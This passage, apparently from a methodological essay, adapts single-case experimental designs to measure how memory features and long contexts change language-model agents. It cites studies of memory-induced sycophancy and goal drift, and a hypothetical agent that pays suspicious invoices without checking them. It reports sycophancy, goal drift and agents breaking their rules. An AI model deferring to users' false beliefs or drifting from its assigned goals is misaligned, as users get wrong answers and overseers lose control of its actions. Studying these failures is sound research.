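| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect on science and medical questions was much smaller. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% with the full chat to 4.3% with Mem0, and MiniMax 2.5's fell slightly with MemOS, from 5.7% to 4.9%. Sycophancy was rare on math questions, which GPT-5.2 almost always answered correctly. Bensal and colleagues suggest that models yield more when a question is ambiguous and they are less confident.

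*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang et al.) also found large increases in sycophancy on factual questions. Across seven memory systems, the sycophancy rate of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 27% without memory to between 44% and 65%, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. Giving the models the full past dialogue raised the rates to 45% and 33%, about as much as the memory systems that raised them least, whereas in MIST the full chat did little harm.

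This is probably because the assistant in MIST usually corrected the user during the chat, so the full chat contained the correction, while the extracted notes often recorded only the user's belief. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant agree with the user instead, GPT-5.2's rate after the full moral chat rose from 6.1% to 15.5%. The two benchmarks also used different models and questions, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

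*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, a median failure rate of 97.8% when 18 models were tested on 200 sycophancy samples. This is not the chance that a memory feature will mislead someone, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that also made other models fail. They also counted a sample as a failure if any of three replies failed. GPT-5.2 failed on 59% of the samples under this rule, compared with 36% with a single reply.

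Their controls are more informative. Without memories, five of the models still failed on about 30% of the samples on average. Some of these failures may come from the judge model, which still received the memories and could have counted a coincidental match as yielding. Pulipaka and colleagues also gave models memories from unrelated samples. On a set of 50 sycophancy samples, this reduced failure rates from 59–100% to 6–42%. Most of the failures therefore depended on the content of the memories rather than their mere presence.

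All three benchmarks support the claim that saving a user's beliefs can make a model defer to them. But they average results over invented memory stores, and the size of the effect depends on the model, the memory system, the subject and the saved notes. A single-case experiment can show whether one user's own store changes their assistant's answers, and a follow-up can look for the note responsible.

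### Twelve pairs of sessions

Suppose a researcher has used an assistant for months and suspects that it agrees with them too readily. Its memory store holds 12 notes. The researcher saves a copy of the store, turns off writing to it, and prepares ten questions. Each has one correct answer and one wrong answer that fits something in the notes. The outcome is the number of questions on which the assistant gives that wrong answer.

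The researcher runs 12 pairs of sessions, one pair a day. A coin toss decides which session in each pair has retrieval on. Every session starts with a new chat and a restored store, and uses the same ten questions in a new random order. These scores are invented:

| Pair | First session | Retrieval on | Retrieval off | On minus off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | On | 2 | 1 | 1 |
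| 3 | Off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | On | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Off | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | On | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 8 | Off | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | On | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | On | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | Off | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | On | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The assistant gives an average of 2.25 of these wrong answers with retrieval on and 1.08 with it off. The difference is 1.17, so memory adds about one wrong answer in ten. The score is worse with retrieval in nine of the 12 pairs, the same in two and better in one. The assistant sometimes makes the same mistakes without the notes, so someone who had tested it only with memory on would have wrongly blamed the notes for all 2.25.

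Comparing the pairs by which condition came first provides a rough check for carryover. The mean difference is 1.0 in the seven pairs that began with retrieval on and 1.4 in the five that began with it off. With so few pairs, a gap that small is no cause for concern. A large gap could mean that the first session was affecting the second, perhaps because the store had not been restored properly.

A randomization test compares the observed difference with the result under each of the 2¹² = 4,096 orders the coin could have produced. The test uses 12 differences rather than the assistant's 240 individual answers because answers within one chat can influence each other.

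With a frozen store and fixed questions, most of the variation between pairs comes from randomness in the model's sampling. More pairs would give a more precise estimate for these ten questions but would not show how the assistant handles others. The researcher could instead draw a new set of ten questions from a larger pool for each pair and use the same ten in both sessions.

The researcher should also include questions that the notes ought to help with, such as a request for dinner ideas from a vegetarian. Otherwise, not using memory at all would look like the best solution. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use preferences only where appropriate, its accuracy with Mem0 on personalized requests fell from 55% to 34%.

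### Finding the note responsible

The 12 pairs show that retrieval changes the answers, but part of the change may come from text added along with the notes, such as the heading "Available memories". On MIST's moral questions, Bensal and colleagues presented the same chat text in different formats. The sycophancy rate was 12.6% with a minimal prompt and 21.4% with the prompt normally used for memories. To separate the effect of the notes from the effect of how they are presented, the researcher can add a third condition with neutral notes of the same length under the same heading. Each block then contains three sessions in random order.

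If the real notes affect the answers, the next step is to find out which ones do. A log of retrieved notes can narrow the search, but the model may have received a note without being influenced by it, as with the note about making sacrifices for a partner, so the researcher has to remove notes and see whether the answers change.

Testing 12 notes one at a time, with 12 pairs of sessions for each, would take 288 sessions. A faster way is to toss a coin for every note before every session and supply only the notes whose toss came up heads. Over 24 sessions, each note will appear in about half of them. The researcher can compare the average score with and without each note, so every session provides some evidence about all 12.

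Some notes will probably look harmful by chance, so this method can only suggest which notes to test. The researcher should test the note that looks most harmful in a new series of pairs, comparing the full store with a copy in which a neutral note replaces that one. Even then, two notes might cause yielding only in combination, in which case replacing either one would seem to solve the problem.

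The note responsible may be accurate. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models often deferred to users whose memory notes described them as experts. A note that the user is a nurse who trusts their own clinical judgment might therefore affect the answers to several medical questions, while a note containing a medical error affects only one.

### Changing the dose in steps

Retrieval can also be partly on, so a researcher can raise or lower it in steps. A changing-criterion design tests whether behavior follows steps like these. In its usual form, the researcher rewards a person for reaching a target and then moves the target. A smoker might earn a reward for smoking no more than 20 cigarettes a day, then 15, then 10. If smoking drops to each new target and stays there until the next, the reward is probably the cause. Varying the length of the phases and briefly returning to an earlier target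 make it harder for a steady decline to produce the same pattern.

For a memory feature, the researcher can change the number of notes supplied. This is an adaptation, because nobody rewards the assistant for reaching a target. The prediction is only that its score will change with the dose. The researcher puts the 12 notes in random order once and always supplies them from the top of the list, so that the second step adds four notes to the first four. The mean number of wrong answers could follow either of these invented patterns:

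| Notes supplied | Sessions | Mean if many notes contribute | Mean if only note 6 matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

A single jump at the second step would point to notes 5 to 8. A gradual climb would suggest that several notes contribute, but that pattern would be hard to establish with so few sessions. A change of a third of an answer is small compared with the variation in the 12 pairs, where scores with retrieval on ranged from 1 to 4.

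In a related test on groups of samples, Pulipaka and colleagues supplied only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but raised the failure rate from 20% to 97% on questions that needed memory. The threshold changed both how many memories the models received and how relevant they were, so the result does not show the effect of the number alone. A fixed random list avoids this problem, and neutral notes can keep the total length the same at every step.

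Adding notes can also introduce conflicts between them. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tasks, the user had changed a preference. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, and 26% when it also retrieved the old one. The two groups had different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a score that rises at one step and falls at the next does not prove that the dose has no effect, because the later notes may correct the earlier ones.

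Since notes take effect immediately, a researcher could also randomize the dose for each session, which protects better against trends than changing it in steps. Steps make more sense for a company that is introducing memory gradually and wants to stop before the assistant yields too often.

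## Multiple-baseline designs, worked on value change in long-running agents

Reversal and alternating-treatments designs need an effect that goes away when the researcher removes the condition, but in a long-running agent the effect may persist. Suppose an agent that pays invoices receives a memory file full of praise for paying on time, and over the next week it writes its own notes about the importance of speed. If the researcher deletes the file, the notes remain. In Tallam's experiment, about two thirds of a shift remained after the original self-description was restored. Correcting a memory may not remove its effect either. Xiang and colleagues describe an outdated preference that still influenced an agent's answer even though the agent recognized the newer one.

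In a multiple-baseline design, the researcher introduces the same condition at different times in several parallel series, called tiers, and doesn't have to undo it. The tiers can be different agents, or different behaviors or settings of one agent. Each tier should change when the condition starts in it, while tiers still in baseline should stay the same. Baer, Wolf and Risley proposed this design in 1968 as the second of two methods, and it has become the usual one. Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues (2022), in *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations*, cite a review in which 79% of single-case studies used it, alone or combined with another design.

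### Three agents and one memory file

Suppose three agents pay invoices for three offices. They have separate memories but use the same hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers. Each agent's system prompt tells it to check suspicious invoices before paying them. At the end of each block, which is one working day, the researcher puts the same ten questions to a fork of each agent and then discards the fork. Every question describes a suspicious invoice that is due today, so the agent must either pay on time or check first. The outcome is the number of questions on which the agent pays before checking.

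The memory file records praise for on-time payments but gives no orders. The researcher draws lots to decide which agent gets it first, then adds it at the start of block 6 for agent 1, block 10 for agent 2 and block 14 for agent 3. These scores are invented, and bold marks the blocks with the file:

| | Blocks 1–5 | Blocks 6–9 | Blocks 10–13 | Blocks 14–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2, 3, 2, 1, 2 | **6, 7, 7, 8** | **7, 7, 8, 7** | **6, 8, 7, 7, 7** |
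| Agent 2 | 3, 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 3 | **7, 8, 7, 8** | **8, 7, 9, 8, 8** |
| Agent 3 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | **6, 6, 7, 6, 7** |

Agent 1's mean rises from 2.0 to 7.1. On its own, this is an AB result, which Slocum and colleagues call a potential treatment effect. Agents 2 and 3 stay low during blocks 6 to 9, which makes it less likely that something affecting all three agents caused the rise. Agent 2 then goes from 2.8 to 7.8 when it gets the file, and agent 3 from 1.8 to 6.4. If the file didn't cause these three rises, something else would have to have raised each agent's score at the block where that agent got the file.

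That reasoning needs flat baselines. In *Remote delivery of culturally adapted prevent-teach-reinforce for families*, Zhu, Machalicek and Wei (2026) coached the mothers of six autistic children. All six mothers used the recommended strategies more once the coaching began, but the effect on the children's challenging behavior was clear in only two families, largely because the behavior was already declining in other families' baselines.

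As in the memory experiment, the researcher also needs a neutral control. Every agent could start block 1 with a neutral file, which is later replaced by a file of the same length containing the praise. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used neutral memories in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, which tests whether stored preferences, such as impatience, change the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool. Across eight models, the rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83 with memories of such preferences and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. They had repeatedly refined the scenarios to stress-test the models, so the higher rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

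### A silent update at block 10

Now suppose the provider replaces the model at the start of block 10 without telling anyone. The new version pays first on about seven of the ten questions, with or without the file. Agent 1 is already at that level, so its scores stay as they were. Agent 2 jumps to the level it would have reached with the file anyway. Neither row in the table changes, and a researcher who had run only those two agents would see two clean effects. Only agent 3's scores are different:

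| Agent 3 | Blocks 1–5 | Blocks 6–9 | Blocks 10–13 | Blocks 14–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | **6, 6, 7, 6, 7** |
| Update at block 10 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 6, 7, 6, 7 | **6, 7, 7, 6, 7** |

With the update, agent 3 changes four blocks before it gets the file and does not change again when the file arrives. The researcher can no longer attribute agent 2's rise to the file. Agent 1's rise at block 6 still needs an explanation, but it is now a single AB result.

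A simple precaution is to put the ten questions to a fresh copy of the model in every block, with the same system prompt and no history. If the fresh copy's answers also jump at block 10, the model has probably changed. If only agent 3's answers jump, the researcher should look for a cause in that agent's files and messages.

### Staggering by date and by length

Slocum and colleagues argue that the starting points must differ in three ways:

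| What must differ between tiers | What it guards against | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date of the change | An outside event | The provider updates the model |
| Number of days in baseline | Change that comes with time | Memory software weakens old notes |
| Number of sessions in baseline | Change that comes with experience of the sessions | The agent's manner shifts as the interaction grows |

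For a language model, the last row also covers length, which the researcher can count in turns. Suppose the researcher starts three agents a month apart and gives each one the file at turn 100. The dates differ, so one update is unlikely to explain all three changes. But if agents on this model tend to change at around turn 100 anyway, every tier will show an apparent effect even if the file has none. Adding the file at turns 100, 180 and 260 separates the two explanations, because a change due to the file should come after each agent receives it, rather than at about turn 100 in all three.

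There is good evidence that models' replies change as a conversation gets longer, even when nobody introduces anything new. For *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into an embedding. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began in a region shared with other models and moved toward an end region of its own. They divided the distance between each model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. A ratio above 1 means that the regions are separate, and the ratios ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the supporter and opponent roles with a neutral one, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated. These are changes in what models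 write during a debate, so they don't establish that values change with length.

Turn counts alone don't show how far apart the starting points are in time either. An agent can get through 80 turns in a few minutes, so three starting points that look far apart on a graph may fall within the same hour, and one update could explain the changes at all three. Slocum and colleagues complain that most published studies report only sessions, which hides this problem, and recommend reporting days and dates as well.

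### Do the agents have to run at the same time?

In the invoice example, all three agents work through block 1 before any of them starts block 2. Behavior analysts call this a concurrent design. In a nonconcurrent design, agent 1 might run in January, agent 2 in March and agent 3 in June, still with baselines of 5, 9 and 13 blocks. Clinical researchers proposed this version in 1981 because patients with the same problem rarely arrive at the same time.

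The traditional objection to the nonconcurrent version is that nobody can check the other tiers on the day the first one changed. If a patient improves in January, there may be no untreated patient to compare with that month. Several textbooks that Slocum and colleagues quote therefore call this version weaker, and one recommends it only when the standard design isn't feasible.

Slocum and colleagues reply that these textbooks rely on the wrong comparison. An untreated tier that stays flat is weak evidence, because an outside event may reach only one tier, as when one child falls ill, or reach every tier but affect only one. For example, a group home might start serving peanut butter sandwiches, which disrupts the behavior of only the residents with a mild allergy. In their view, stronger evidence comes from repeating the change within each tier at well-separated times. With three tiers,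 a different outside event would have to coincide with each start of treatment to explain the results. Nonconcurrent tiers can be months apart, which makes it even less likely that one event affects two of them.

Kratochwill, Levin and colleagues (2022) accept part of this in *Examining and Enhancing the Methodological Quality of Nonconcurrent Multiple-Baseline Designs*. They consider the nonconcurrent version acceptable and propose strengthening it with more replication and randomization, but they still generally prefer the concurrent version. Horner and Machalicek (2022) agree in *Honoring Uncontrolled Events*. They imagine three teachers who pass along one copy of an enjoyable social studies program, and each class happens to start it on the day its social skills training begins. All three classes improve because of the program rather than the training. Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues (2022)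 answer in *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs* that this would require three perfectly timed coincidences, which would undermine a concurrent design too.

Clinical researchers continue to use nonconcurrent designs. *Developmentally Tailored Telehealth-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Adolescents with Body Dysmorphic Disorder* describes a trial that randomly assigned 16 participants to baselines of one, two or three weeks. *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism* acknowledges that its data may amount to a series of AB demonstrations.

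#### Which design suits a hosted model

Slocum and colleagues' argument is convincing for people but weaker for agents on a hosted model. A model update is a nearly ideal case for comparing tiers, because it can reach all the agents at once and they answer the same questions with the same weights. The agents could still respond differently because of their histories, and a provider might move some accounts to the new version before others. Even so, a model update is much more likely to show up in an untreated agent's data than one child's illness is to show up in the data of another, untreated child.

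| Threat | All agents run together | Agents run months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Untreated agents probably change too | It would have to coincide with several starts |
| Change with length | Different baseline lengths guard against it | The same |
| An event in one agent, such as a corrupted file | The other agents do not reveal it, so replication has to | The same |
| The provider retires the model | Less likely during a short experiment | Later agents may need a different model |
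| Leakage between agents | Possible while they work | Possible through files that earlier agents leave behind |

The clinical reason for running tiers separately also mostly doesn't apply to agents, since a researcher can start three on the same morning. Running tiers together should therefore be the default. Running them at different times makes sense when companies deploy their agents at different times, or when the researcher wants to know whether an effect persists after a change of model.

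The dates when agents receive the memory file must be unrelated to the dates of their model updates. If a company adds the file to each agent whenever it moves that agent to a newer model, the two changes will always happen together, and adding more agents won't help separate their effects.

### When one agent's condition reaches another

A multiple-baseline design requires the condition to affect only the agent that receives it, but agents that work together can influence one another in many ways. In the AI Village, a project that Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, agents have their own virtual computers and memory files but share a group chat, email and Google Docs. If the invoice agents had the same arrangement, agent 1 could post a tip in block 7 about paying quickly, and agent 3 could save it.

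Experiments suggest that agents can influence one another. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), Imas, Hall and Nguyen gave agents different kinds of work and treatment. Some agents that did grinding, repetitive tasks became more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in, and passed such views on when asked to write instructions for future agents. Gizmodo reported that the type of work and forced revisions mattered, while tone and pay had little effect. The experiment measured stated attitudes, so it doesn't establish that later agents would have made different choices. Ko and Geiping observed more direct influence when they paired different models. Claude Haiku's partners shifted strongly toward its style, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily toward the style of its partners.

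Leakage usually hides an effect. If agents 2 and 3 pick up agent 1's enthusiasm for speed, their scores rise during baseline, and the researcher may attribute the change to an outside event even though the file worked. Slocum and colleagues trace this difficulty to a 1975 paper by Kazdin and Kopel. The design assumes that the treatment affects only one tier and that outside events affect all of them, but either assumption can be false. Testing a fresh copy with no memory helps here too, because its answers should change after an update but not after a leak.

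It is better to prevent leaks between agents by giving each one its own account, memory store, folders and login details, and by allowing no messages between them. The researcher can also put a harmless unique phrase in each agent's memory file and search the other agents' contexts for it. Finding the phrase would prove a leak, but a failed search proves little because an agent can pass on an idea in its own words. If the agents' normal work requires them to cooperate, each tier should be a whole team.

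### Goal drift in earlier experiments

Most research on changing goals in agents compares groups of runs. In the experiment that much of it builds on, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent one goal, such as maximizing profit, while emails and news articles pushed for another, such as cutting emissions. A baseline run had no such pressure. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its assigned goal, then

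goal drift through actions = φ(baseline run) − φ(test run),

with negative values counted as zero. An agent that invested 80% of its budget as instructed in the baseline run and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

When simply told to pursue profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted significantly less when told that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions. In another version, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still chose the right purchases after 64. The agents failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

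Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Replacing the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length produced much less drift in most cases, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They concluded that agents tend to continue patterns in their context, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

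In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models did better, with practically no drift over 30 steps of the same kind of pressure in seven of the eight model versions they tested. But when models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, though GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the models took over from the same GPT-4o mini run, so another history might have given different results. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered much better.

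Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring values in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and a rule that favored one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Comments in the code argued for the other value. They also reversed the rule and ran both versions without the comments. When the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from never violating the efficiency rule to violating it in every run by the ninth task. With the rule reversed, it drifted little. This asymmetry suggests that the pressure brought out a preference the model already had from training, rather than giving it a new one.

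None of these three studies tested whether the shift lasted into a new session, but *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did. In each of 1,600 tasks, an agent had a five-turn chat with a user who made a questionable claim. The researchers then wiped the conversation, temporary tool outputs and cache, keeping only the notes the agent had chosen to save, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away was never correct and called the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as a preference and later recommended the method in a decluttering guide for someone else.

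Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, the agents' later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% of runs where they hadn't. The agents decided what to save, so part of the gap may exist because they saved the claims they found more convincing. A test with one model provides better evidence that saving increases reliance, because a strong instruction against saving lowered the rate to that of runs with no saved claim. Editing the note afterward helped less, lowering the rate from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. Newer models relied on the claim much less overall. In one framework, the rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6 Sol.

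We don't yet know whether a saved note also has a weeks-long effect on how an agent chooses between goals, but a staggered experiment with repeated measurements could test this.

### A changed value, or something simpler?

If an invoice agent starts paying first, its values need not have changed. "Goal drift" is a loose term. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also applies it to an agent that gets absorbed in a subtask, such as a checker that keeps rejecting work that is already good enough. Before claiming a changed value, the researcher should test three simpler explanations on forks:

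| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction: some text now tells the agent to pay first | Remove that text and leave everything else | The agent checks again |
| Lost instruction: the rule about checking has dropped out of the context | Put the rule back where it was | The agent checks again |
| Lower competence: the agent no longer recognizes or knows how to check a suspicious invoice | Use the same invoices with no deadline | The agent still doesn't check them |
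| Changed value: the agent gives more weight to speed | Start a new session with the original rule and current memory, and ask about new conflicts between speed and checking | The agent still favors speed, and none of the other tests explains it |

The agent can also change its own instructions. It might turn the praise into a note such as "always pay by the due date", then treat that note as an order in a later session. Mao and colleagues found that 38.8% of runs produced a saved note that gave the user's claim more authority than the user had. The researcher therefore has to read the agent's notes as well as the file.

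Obeying an old instruction is also different from holding a value. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched. Because the old goal was also an instruction, the failure to switch shows how strongly a model's history can keep it acting as before, but it is weak evidence of what the model prefers.

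The agent called Paul, from the study of the missing persona prompt, is an example of an agent that lost an instruction. Putting the rule back is an imperfect test for this, because it also reminds the agent of the rule, and a reminder might temporarily override a changed value. The researcher should first check the exact text the model received, because if the rule was there all along, the agent didn't lose it.

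Competence problems can look like drift. In one test by Saebo and colleagues, two models increasingly broke a rule that favored convenience, even without pressure. A judge model looked for planned violations and found none, so the models may simply have failed to follow the rule. Menon and colleagues saw agents put new money into the right stocks but keep the wrong ones they already held, and counted this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agents to use the whole budget. In a related test, adding that requirement to a vaguer prompt was enough for GPT-5-mini to follow the goal consistently.

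Reading transcripts is a poor substitute for these tests. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tries to distinguish agents that act on outdated information from agents that use current information but reason badly. Two passes by the same judge model agreed fairly well (kappa 0.67), but a judge from another model family agreed with it much less (kappa 0.37).

Comparing runs with and without a suspect memory is more informative. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses such pairs to measure whether a memory changes the agent's next action, including its choice of tool and settings, and whether it affects security or task completion. A changed action is not necessarily harmful, since the agent may still finish the task safely.

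### Running the experiment on working agents

If a compaction summary drops the rule in the same block in which the researcher adds the file, it may be unclear which change affected the agent's behavior. Ding and colleagues found that compaction barely changed persona on average, but a particular rule may still be lost. If the software allows it, the researcher should trigger compaction at the same block numbers in every agent and keep it away from the starting points. Otherwise, the researcher should log when compaction happened and what the summary left out.

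Earlier actions can also distort the measure. The drift score that Arike and colleagues used adds up all investments during the test, so an agent that goes wrong for five steps and then corrects itself still has a positive score. Menon and colleagues instead measured the portfolio at each step:

goal drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total,

where the three amounts are the money in stocks that match the goal, the money in stocks that conflict with it, and the total budget. This score can return to zero if the agent sells the wrong stocks. But it still depends on old purchases, so it may rise slowly after a sudden change in the agent's choices. The ten invoice questions avoid this, provided that every fork starts with the same set of test invoices and account balances, whatever the agent has paid that day.

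The invoice forks need a simulated payment tool so that they never make real payments. Mao and colleagues ran each task in a sandbox, a closed-off copy of the working environment, which they restored from a clean state and discarded afterward. The memory file is a bigger problem because, if it works, the live agent may start paying fraudulent invoices. The researcher should then use agents that do only simulated work, or require a person to approve every payment. Agents may recognize simulated work as a test, and Menon and colleagues saw signs of this in some transcripts.

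Long histories make these experiments expensive. Arike and colleagues left the 64-step runs out of their follow-up tests because of the computing cost. The invoice experiment needs 3 × 18 × 10 = 540 answers. If each fork reads 100,000 tokens of history, the total is 54 million tokens, or 270 million with five replies per question. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so asking all the questions in a block together can save money. If the budget is still too small, the researcher can ask fewer questions in the middle of long stable phases, while still asking all three agents the full set around each starting point.

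## What the design standards require

In the invoice experiment, agent 1 had a baseline of five working days. In 2010 that was long enough for the highest rating under the best-known standards for single-case experiments, those of the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC). The WWC (2022) now asks for six measurements in Version 5.0 of its handbook. The WWC is a US Department of Education program that reviews research on what helps students learn, so its rules apply to studies of language models only by analogy, but most of them carry over well.

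### The current rules

The WWC rates a study as "meets standards without reservations", "meets standards with reservations" or "does not meet standards". To avoid the lowest rating, the researcher, rather than a parent or teacher, must decide when each case changes condition. The researcher must also publish every data point in a graph or table, not only phase averages.

When people score behavior by observing it, a second person must score at least 20% of the data points, including some from each case and each phase. The two scorers must agree on at least 80% of items or reach 0.60 on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Because either is enough, scorers can pass with little agreement beyond chance. In the earlier example of a rare behavior, they would pass by agreeing on 92% of conversations, even though their kappa was only 0.16.

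The design must also allow at least three attempts to show the effect, at three different times. An ABAB experiment qualifies because it has three changes of condition, while AB and ABA experiments have too few. The minimum of three is a convention, and Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Single-Case Design Technical Documentation*, the pilot version of the standards, that it has no formal basis.

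The minimum number of measurements depends on the design:

| Design | Structure | Points for the top rating | Points for the middle rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Two phases per condition, as in ABAB | Six in the first baseline, five in each later phase | Three in each phase |
| Multiple baseline | Three tiers that run at the same time and change at three different times | Six in each baseline, five in each treatment phase | Three in each phase |
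| Alternating treatments | No more than two sessions in a row under one condition, unless the order is completely random | Five per condition | Four per condition |
| Changing criterion | At least three changes of criterion | As for a reversal | As for a reversal |

Agent 1's short baseline would limit the invoice experiment to the middle rating. A fourth agent with a longer baseline could have raised the rating, since the WWC rates a study by the best subset of its data that still forms a complete design. The memory experiment had 12 sessions per condition, more than twice the minimum.

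A phase of only three points counts as long enough if all three are identical. This exception is risky with language models because identical scores may come from a judge model that gives nearly every reply the same score, as one did in Zhang and Yang's test, rather than from stable behavior. Before relying on the exception, a researcher should check that the judge gives different scores to replies that clearly differ.

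To earn the top rating, reversal and multiple-baseline designs must pass a check for a trend in the baseline. Reviewers measure the trend with the nonoverlap of all pairs (NAP). They pair every earlier value with every later one and calculate the share of pairs in which the later value is better, counting ties as half. If the NAP is above 0.85 when they compare the last three points of the first baseline with the earlier ones, the case was already improving, and the study drops to the middle rating. In a reversal design, reviewers also compare the return to baseline with the first baseline, using the same limit. The What Works Clearinghouse calls 0.85 "relatively arbitrary" and intends it to catch only egregious problems.

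The formal tutor's ABAB experiment passes both checks. In its first baseline, the tutor gave 5, 7 and 6 out-of-persona answers, then 8, 6 and 7. Lower is better, so the later three values score only 2 out of 9 when compared with each of the earlier three, counting ties as half. That gives a NAP of 0.22. Comparing the second baseline with the first gives 22 out of 42, or 0.52, close to the 0.50 expected if nothing had changed. In the version where the tutor's counts stayed near 3 after the reminder stopped, this second comparison would give a NAP of 1. That study would still get the middle rating, even though it provides no more evidence of an effect than an AB design, because the WWC rates the design and judges the effect separately.

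### How the role of visual analysis changed

In the 2010 pilot, at least two trained reviewers judged the effect by checking each graph for changes in level, trend and variability. They rated the evidence strong if the graph showed the effect three times with no failures, and moderate if it showed the effect three times with at least one failure. They rated fewer than three effects as no evidence.

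In *What's New in Version 4.1 of the WWC Standards and Procedures Handbooks?*, Valentine, Taylor and Caverly explain how the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) replaced this judgment in 2020. Reviewers now calculate a design-comparable effect size in standard deviations, so that the WWC can combine the result with those of group experiments. Version 4.1 also dropped a rule that single-case studies could count toward a teaching method's rating only if there were at least five of them, by three separate teams, with 20 cases in total.

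| | 2010 pilot | Version 4.1 (2020) | Version 5.0 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline, top rating | Five points | Five points | Six points |
| Scorer agreement | 20% of the data in each condition | 20% of the data in each condition | 20% of all data |
| Size or presence of an effect | Reviewers read the graph | Reviewers calculate an effect size | Reviewers calculate an effect size |
| Baseline trend and reversal | Reviewers read the graph | No numerical check | Reviewers calculate the NAP |

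Some of the experts behind the pilot disliked the change. Kratochwill, Horner and colleagues (2021), in *Single-case design standards*, argue that Version 4.1 may work best as a standard for combining studies. They want reviewers to use visual analysis again to check that a study meets the design standards and to look for problems that arose during the study, such as outliers, missing data and dropouts. They also want reviewers to make clear which studies in a synthesis met the standards. In a follow-up, *Single-case intervention research design standards*, Kratochwill, Horner and colleagues (2023) distinguish between using the standards to plan experiments and using them to review the literature.

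The effect size in Version 4.1 requires at least three cases, so an ABAB experiment on one conversation with a language model could get the top rating for its design but no effect size. The graph is still the main evidence of what happened in that conversation.

Publishing design standards does not guarantee more rigorous research. *Estimating the Impact of Design Standards on the Rigor of a Subset* (2021) examined single-case studies in special education journals and found that the trend in their rigor did not change after the WWC standards appeared.

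### The dispute over five points

*Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs* (Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman, 2019) objects to requiring five data points in every phase. The research division of the Council for Exceptional Children, a professional association for special education, adopted the paper as its position.

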